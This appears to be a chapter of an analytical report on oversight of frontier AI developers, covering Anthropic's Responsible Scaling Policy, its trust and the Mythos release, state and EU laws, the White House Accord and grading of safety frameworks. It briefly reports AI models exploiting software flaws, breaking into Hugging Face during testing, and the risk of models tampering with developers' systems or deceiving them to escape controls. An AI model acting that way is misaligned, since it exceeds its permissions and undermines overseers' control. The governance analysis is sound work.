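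The officer's role comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary frontier safety framework, which took effect in July. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms as severe as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The trust's power over the directors comes from a special share in the company.

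### Who decides and who hears afterwards

Most decisions under the policy depend on a Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The company publishes a report every three to six months, covering every public model and some that only employees use. Experts inside the company draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it.

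| Matter | Who decides | Whom they consult | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and officer | Staff, usually also outside experts | Directors, trust and at least 200 employees |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive, officer, directors and trust must all approve | Staff, usually also outside experts | At least 200 employees |
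| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Directors | |
| Change to the policy | Directors, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Trust | The public, by the date of the change |
| Confirmed breach with a material safety risk | Management investigates and corrects it | | Directors |

The trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, but Anthropic does not have to delay a release until the reviewers finish. Management reports breaches to the directors every quarter, but the policy does not require anyone to tell the trust about them.

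The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of breaches. One person thus helps to write the rules, applies them and hears complaints about them, whereas American bank regulators wanted people with no stake in a model to validate it. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting employees report a breach to an executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one director.

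The policy is less clear about what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Since both must approve a Risk Report, either can presumably block it. But the officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints them, how long they serve, or who can dismiss them. An officer who expected to be dismissed for blocking a report might approve it anyway.

The directors and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk played a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model. This gives the trust a veto that few outside bodies have in any company. Marginal risk is the danger that a company's own model adds to the danger already present from other developers' models. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a new model could help terrorists, but that a rival already sold one that was just as helpful. The total danger would be high, but the extra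 danger from Anthropic's release might be small.

The trigger for this veto is weak because the policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role". The chief executive and the officer would probably judge this first, and if they conclude that it did not, the decision stays with them. Anthropic wrote a better trigger for outside review, which is compulsory when the public version of a report on its most capable models omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the directors and the trust can each declare that the omitted information is important. Using the same wording for the veto would let the trust claim its vote on marginal risk.

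### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied releases more closely to fixed conditions. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below certain danger thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company needed the safeguards required at that level, or interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were ready.

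Version 3.0 replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

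The argument is reasonable, but any company in a race has a motive to accept it. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. For example, if it had a model that could automate its own research, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk. If some competitors would soon have such a model, it would also wait if it had strong evidence that they could all make that argument and that its own safeguards fell short of theirs. Both promises depend on knowledge of competitors' work that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

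The old thresholds had also become harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed one of the thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to make a convincing argument about risk instead of following a fixed list of controls, which gives more power to the people who judge the argument. Deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks takes a director more expertise and time than checking whether a required safeguard exists.

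Risk Reports do give outsiders more to examine. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use them to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Version 3.2 of the RSP, on 29 April, later strengthened the trust by giving it the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and by making regular briefings a formal requirement.

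### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first new model Anthropic assessed under the rewritten policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long technical report on the model, describes most of the process.

Anthropic first checked the model before employees could use it widely, because early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours before internal deployment to review a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A day is short for such a review, but most of the mandates in the earlier cases start with the public release.

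Anthropic then assessed the model's abilities. It ran automated tests, had experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge, and held trials to measure how much the model helped people plan work with viruses. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it as well. The company reached a separate conclusion for each danger in its policy:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: Anthropic could not be confident that the model was below the threshold, so it applied filters and access controls. It judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".
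- New kinds of chemical and biological weapons: the model did not pass the threshold, partly because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning.
- Automated AI research: the model did not pass this threshold either, but Anthropic held that conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.
- Misaligned behaviour: the risk was very low but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic's specialists next write up their findings and ask colleagues for criticism, but the company's account of the release process does not include what the colleagues said about Mythos. Anthropic also wrote a separate report on the danger that the model might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, and planned to ask the report's internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

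The specialists' findings and the criticism then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how the new model changes the analysis in the last Risk Report. The system card mentions only the officer at this stage, although the officer and the chief executive decide together on a full Risk Report. The overall conclusion for Mythos was that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic nevertheless decided not to release Mythos generally. In tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic therefore offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. In a footnote, Anthropic said that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

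The policy therefore did not require the most important decision about Mythos. In its account, Anthropic does not say who made the decision, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the directors or the trust had a say. The trust may have received notice, because the company writes that updates to its risk assessments generally follow the same internal process as Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not mention a notice in the account.

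The case is encouraging because Anthropic held its most capable model back from general sale even though its policy would have allowed it. It also shows a gap in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for the four dangers listed above but not for hacking. The next time a model is this good at hacking, the policy will not require Anthropic to hold it back, and a competitor may have released a similar model first.

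Critics also disputed whether Anthropic had met its own deadline. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that the company published its analysis of the model's risks later than the policy required. The argument depends on when Anthropic first publicly deployed Mythos. Microsoft and OpenAI faced much the same question about the Bing test in India. The officer responsible for Anthropic's compliance also interprets terms such as public deployment, and so decides what counts as compliance.

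### The trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, and its directors must also weigh the interests of the people it affects. In 2023 Anthropic added an outside trust, which was to elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

The trust has five seats. In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the fifth seat was empty. Trustees own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic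 (2026), so they do not gain financially from a launch.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed in October, explains how the company divides votes. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts that majority at four of the seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public investors cannot outvote the founders on these matters.

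These powers apply to different votes. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to replace the trust's four directors, and the trust has no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg describes two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It also lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

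The trust's majority has been weaker in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from early October, noted that one of the four directors elected by the trust had resigned in May and that the trust had not filled the seat. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Two of the shareholder-elected directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. In a tie, the chief executive normally had the deciding vote. The charter may have changed at the listing, but a trust gives up much of its power when it leaves a seat empty for months.

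The directors also have a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust appears to have elected both. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives duties to the directors as a whole but none to this committee. The Reuters report also says that the trust's control exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

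Before the prospectus appeared, much about the trust was secret. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The forum post describes a narrower power. Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust could act through its directors, but this requirement did not give the trust a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

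### Who has the final word

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the directors on whether to release a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker also found the prospectus unclear on this.

The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns decisions about catastrophic risks, but it has no rule for a deadlock between the chief executive and the officer, and it does not assign decisions about lesser dangers. The directors could presumably overrule management on any release, since they can dismiss the chief executive, but they would first have to know of a reason to do so.

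Some would reply that the trust does not need a veto over products. A body that chooses most of the directors can change who runs the company, which affects every later release as well as the current one. As with OpenAI's committee, management cannot dismiss the directors the trust elected. The trustees would need staff and technical knowledge to judge each model, but they can choose directors on character and general competence. A chief executive who knows that the directors take safety seriously may also drop a risky plan before anyone has to vote on it.

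This arrangement works well for a long disagreement about the company's direction but poorly for a dispute over a single launch. Suppose the chief executive and the officer approve a release on Monday and plan to launch on Thursday. They must notify the trust "promptly", which could mean Tuesday. Alarmed trustees would then have two days to persuade their directors to call a meeting and vote against the launch. If one of the four seats is empty and the other directors support the launch, the vote could be tied and the chief executive might decide it. The trust could replace a director who refused to help, but it probably couldn't do so by Thursday.

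Directors may also hesitate to remove a chief executive over one model because the step is so drastic. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors objected, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, led to the dismissal. Still, the episode suggests that directors with a clear legal right to act can lose if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

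Anthropic could keep its structure and close much of this gap with a short addition to the policy:

Management notifies the directors and the trust at least seven days before it releases a significantly more capable model, whatever the type of risk. During that time either body may suspend the release for up to 30 days. Only a majority of the directors elected by the trust may end the suspension early.

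A suspension would give the directors time to investigate without requiring the trustees to approve every product. The seven-day figure is invented. An urgent security repair would need an exception.

Neither the policy nor Anthropic's account of the Mythos decision records a case in which the trust, the directors or an internal reviewer changed a release. The trust could describe such a case in its own commentary, which closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. If the trust regularly disclosed there how often it had objected and how management responded, that would be better evidence of its influence than its formal powers are.

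Reviews have led to changes in the policy. In 2024, Anthropic checked its compliance and found several small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, but the company still responded to missing a deadline by extending it. Under the current policy, such a change would need the directors' approval, and they would have to consult the trust first.

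## Laws and commitments that prescribe internal oversight

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its directors can amend it. Lawmakers have begun to mandate parts of such policies. The European Union and three American states have adopted rules on internal oversight for companies that build the most advanced AI models. In September 2026, six of those companies also made commitments on internal oversight to the White House.

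These rules apply only to developers of very large general-purpose models, so they do not cover most of the organisations in the earlier cases, such as the energy supplier that buys a chatbot, the hospital with a sepsis alert, or Axon with its Taser drone. The rules also concentrate on catastrophes, so they would not normally cover a chatbot that flirts with children, even at Meta. Companies still decide the mandates of most oversight boards.

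| Instrument | Covered companies | Internal functions | Documents | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | Safety framework and model reports | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Governance practices of the company's choice, and an anonymous reporting channel | Published framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
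| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Governance practices of the company's choice | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | As in California, plus an audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Safety team, outside auditor, independent committee of directors | Roadmap for technical controls | No legal penalty |

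### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, so a developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

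The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold so that the duties would still apply only to the most advanced models.

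Commitment 8 in the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A committee of the directors can do this, or another independent body such as a council.
- Ownership means managing the risk and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product.
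- Support and monitoring means helping with risk assessments and checking that the process works. An executive such as a chief risk officer does this, and may not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means telling the overseeing body whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit would normally do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that follows this pattern can presume it has met the requirement, but it may divide the work differently to suit its structure. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

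Suppose a developer wants to let a new model run software without supervision. The head of research owns the risk, so must arrange safeguards and respond if the model breaks into another company's systems. The chief risk officer's staff assess the model and may disagree with the head of research about the results. Internal audit checks whether their tests were adequate and took place as the company promised, but does not need to repeat them. The directors' committee then has sources of information other than the person who wants to use the model.

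At Google, executives received the Bard assessment after the head of the review team had edited it. A separate assurance function might have told them what the reviewers originally recommended. At Anthropic, someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to judge whether the process the officer runs is adequate.

The chapter also covers resources, which companies often leave out of a mandate. Management must ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team without enough computing power may have to ask the research department for the machines it needs to test that department's model.

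The code is more precise than most company charters about when a model must be assessed. A developer must define and justify in its framework the points at which it will run lighter tests. These points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, or who has access to the model and which tools the model can use. The developer must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards. A rule based on the amount of further training would have left less room for dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a new review, though each developer still sets its own thresholds.

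The chapter does not give the overseeing committee of directors a veto. A developer may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risk is acceptable, but the developer writes the criteria and can leave the decision to executives. The committee could therefore do everything the code describes without deciding whether a model is released.

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers to request information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

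### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework on catastrophic risk and follow it. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the subjects the framework must cover, including safeguards, outside testing, security, incident response and "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest. The law does not require a committee, designate an officer or give anyone a veto. A company with a strong oversight board can describe it in the framework, but a company could probably comply without one by naming a manager.

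SB 53 is more specific about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model used by staff could evade the company's oversight. The developer sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

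This moves the trigger earlier than in most of the company mandates, which begin with a public release. But "extensively" is open to interpretation. A developer might not count 50 researchers testing a model for a month as extensive use, although a model with internet access could do serious harm in that time.

The thresholds for harm are also high. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the statute's definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also qualify, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing,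 so the company might have had no duty to report a similar intrusion under this definition.

The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or breaks its own framework. If a company's framework promises that a review committee will see every model's test results, that promise is therefore enforceable. The company can later withdraw the promise, but it must publish a materially changed framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

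The law also gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the people running a project. Companies must give employees who work on critical risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations internally. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. Quarterly updates may be too slow when a launch is imminent, but the company may pass on urgent reports sooner.

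### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, reviews how California is implementing SB 53. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks their claims. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors defend this division because companies have much of the technical knowledge and AI changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on the right practices in advance.

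In the year after SB 53 passed, some of the dangers it anticipated became real. According to the paper, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The paper still describes the law as a first step. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, and it has to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

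Some basic choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail matters most for oversight boards. If a company can write only that "senior leaders review significant risks", neither the public nor an auditor can tell which leaders or risks it means. The framework would begin to serve as a charter if the company had to name the reviewing body, the events that trigger a review and the person who can overrule the result.

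The report offers informed advice on implementation, but it does not show that SB 53 has made internal boards more effective. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including one author now at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports. Ziosi also helped lead the drafting of the EU's safety chapter. These ties do not discredit the report, but it is not the work of complete outsiders.

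### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially stronger than California's SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version the legislature passed because it would have required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group wanted the public to have some recourse against a company that followed its own policy but failed to protect people.

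Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is much closer to SB 53 than the earlier version was and no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $3 million penalty would be a very small expense for the company with €20 billion in turnover.

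New York kept one important difference, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff may have experience telling a working risk committee from one that exists only on paper. However, the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower provisions.

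Illinois went further than either state by requiring independent audits. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

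The Illinois law requires a system for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires a very similar system, although the law firm also presents the Illinois one as an advance on California. Employees in Illinois can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. Only the state can enforce the New York and Illinois laws, whereas employees in California can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

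The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, so the audit's value depends heavily on what the company wrote in its framework.

If a developer's framework says that "a senior committee reviews test results before each major release", and an auditor finds minutes of six meetings for last year's six major releases, the developer has complied. This is true even if each meeting lasted ten minutes and the members saw only a one-page summary. If the framework instead says that members receive the full results three working days in advance, that they may question the testers without managers present, and that the minutes record any objection and the reply, an auditor could check each requirement. The auditor might then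 find that the committee received the results on time for only two of the six releases.

The second framework gives the auditor more to examine, but the developer could also breach it in five more ways, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish the first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft did not sign. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

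1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

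The structure resembles the EU code's division of responsibility and the controls in a bank. It also covers training, so it would have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents during testing.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent committee of directors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it owns, on the list of companies.

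The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

The Accord also leaves important terms undefined. The companies have not agreed who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone will publish the findings. They have set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm on 30 December, before the firm has examined anything. The "minimum internal standards" may differ from company to company. The Accord does not define an independent committee. Most members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also help run the business as directors, and an outsider cannot tell whether that would disqualify them.

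Two auditing firms have objected to the lack of rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the gap a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some reason to prefer one who asks few questions. However, both firms would also benefit from rules that favour established auditors.

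### Does the law produce oversight or paperwork?

Supporters of legal duties can point to how easily companies have closed or weakened their boards. Google ended its external council before the first meeting, and Axon replaced an ethics board that had disagreed with it. OpenAI's agreement with California would make its committee much harder to remove. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied, the two in finance were also the most settled, in an industry where supervisors had for over a decade expected banks to review their models.

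The law also makes records more reliable. Without it, a company can publish a flattering description of its review process in a blog post and then ignore it. Under SB 53, a materially false statement about compliance can lead to a penalty, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a wider move from self-reporting by developers to independent verification. An auditor with a legal role can ask for minutes that outside critics could see only after a leak or a lawsuit.

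The argument against fining developers for breaking their own frameworks is that they will write narrow ones to limit their liability. Every extra promise adds risk, so developers have reason to leave out anything the law doesn't specifically require. OpenAI provides some evidence for this. Its promise to halt development of the most dangerous models appears only in its voluntary framework, and the framework it wrote to comply with the new laws is more permissive.

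However, the same document also covers smaller disasters and adds manipulation to the list of risks. Legal definitions therefore seem to have widened OpenAI's commitments where the rules were specific, while the company promised less where it had a choice. Two documents from one company cannot establish a general pattern, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for the differences.

Meta's experience also supports both arguments. Its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission kept privacy reviews going for more than a decade, but could not ensure that the people filling in the forms thought hard about their answers. Zvika Krieger, the former Meta director, recalled that some self-assessments were mere box-ticking.

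A law can reliably require things that an outsider can check, such as a named committee, a meeting, a record or a deadline, but it is much harder to require committee members to be curious or brave. Lawmakers can still reduce the incentive to write narrow or vague frameworks by setting a minimum for every company. For example, New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require every framework to name who decides on a release, who may overrule that person and which changes reopen the decision.

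The Illinois audit covers compliance, but auditors could also assess whether a company's risk processes are adequate, as internal assurance does under the EU code. If auditors could report that a framework was inadequate even though the company followed it, directors would have a reason to improve it. Judging adequacy requires more expertise and invites more disagreement than checking compliance, and a developer would probably want to contest the judgement before publication. Illinois has until 2028 to learn from the Accord's auditors, provided the companies disclose those auditors' findings.

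## Studies that compare mandates, and proposals for writing them

An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a safety framework is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) derives one from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grades 12 AI developers against that standard, and the highest score is 34%.

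### Twelve frameworks, graded

The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They broke good practice into 65 criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each company received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero meant its framework did not mention the subject, and 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher graded the governance criteria, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

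Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. On governance it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap exists because companies could borrow committees, risk officers and auditors from other industries but mostly have not, whereas nobody yet has good methods for some of the technical work.

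One governance criterion is whether the board of directors has a committee that oversees decisions about risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approved changes to the policy and received reports, but the policy did not name a risk committee. The study counts all three as having such oversight, which is generous to Anthropic. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Another criterion covers bodies outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for a passing reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The other companies scored zero.

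| Company | Directors' risk committee | Body outside the directors | Managers' risk committee | Advisory committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

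Only OpenAI scored above 50% in two of these columns, but ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks therefore explain that decision much better than they identify anyone who can challenge it.

The overall ranking shows little of this because, under the study's weights, a directors' committee and an outside body each count for 2.5% of the total. OpenAI's committee contributed only about two of the company's 33 points. The individual scores are more informative about oversight.

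The study's authors emphasise that it grades documents rather than conduct. Its scores can understate what a company does, as when Microsoft scored zero for a managers' risk committee despite having a Responsible AI Council. They can also overstate it. xAI promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. OpenAI's score of 90% does not show whether its committee examined the evidence on GPT-6 Astra. The criteria also reward commitments regardless of their quality, so a company can score well for having a danger threshold that is too high to matter.

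Google DeepMind lost marks when it rewrote its framework, because the earlier version named three councils that would review decisions and the later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may have kept meeting as before. In the study's appendix, the researchers still praise DeepMind for having them, so they seem not to have updated every part of their work. They also graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, to write the framework that came third. Readers can check for favouritism, since the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Nobody has tested whether companies with higher scores cause less harm.

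### An audit at AstraZeneca

Learning how a company applies its rules from day to day requires observing it. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca, a drug company with about 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI. They also interviewed people about the process.

AstraZeneca published five AI principles in November 2020, including fairness and human oversight. The company is decentralised, and it let each business area set up its own AI governance as long as this was consistent with the principles. It also wrote two company-wide documents, a compliance document that broke the principles into more concrete statements and an online playbook for developers. For the whole company, it created an AI resolution board to review high-risk uses and a service to advise project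 teams. In late 2021 an outside firm audited AstraZeneca's processes against the principles, and the company's internal audit department coordinated the work.

Earlier research on such audits had mostly proposed ways to measure or display what an algorithm does. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were management problems familiar to multinationals: deciding what the audit covered, getting separate businesses to meet the same standard, explaining the changes to staff and measuring whether anything had improved.

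AstraZeneca's work shows why it is hard to decide which systems count as AI. Its researchers have always used statistics to judge whether a drug works. They also use software that links findings about diseases, analyses medical images and sorts reports of side effects by severity. If "AI" meant anything that finds patterns in data, the resolution board might have to review the statistics of ordinary drug trials. If it meant only machine learning, the board would not review handwritten rules for sorting side effects, though a mistake in those rules could delay the response to a dangerous drug just as long as a machine-learning error could. A mandate can avoid much of this argument by defining its scope in terms of what a system does, as Microsoft did for every product said to infer emotions.

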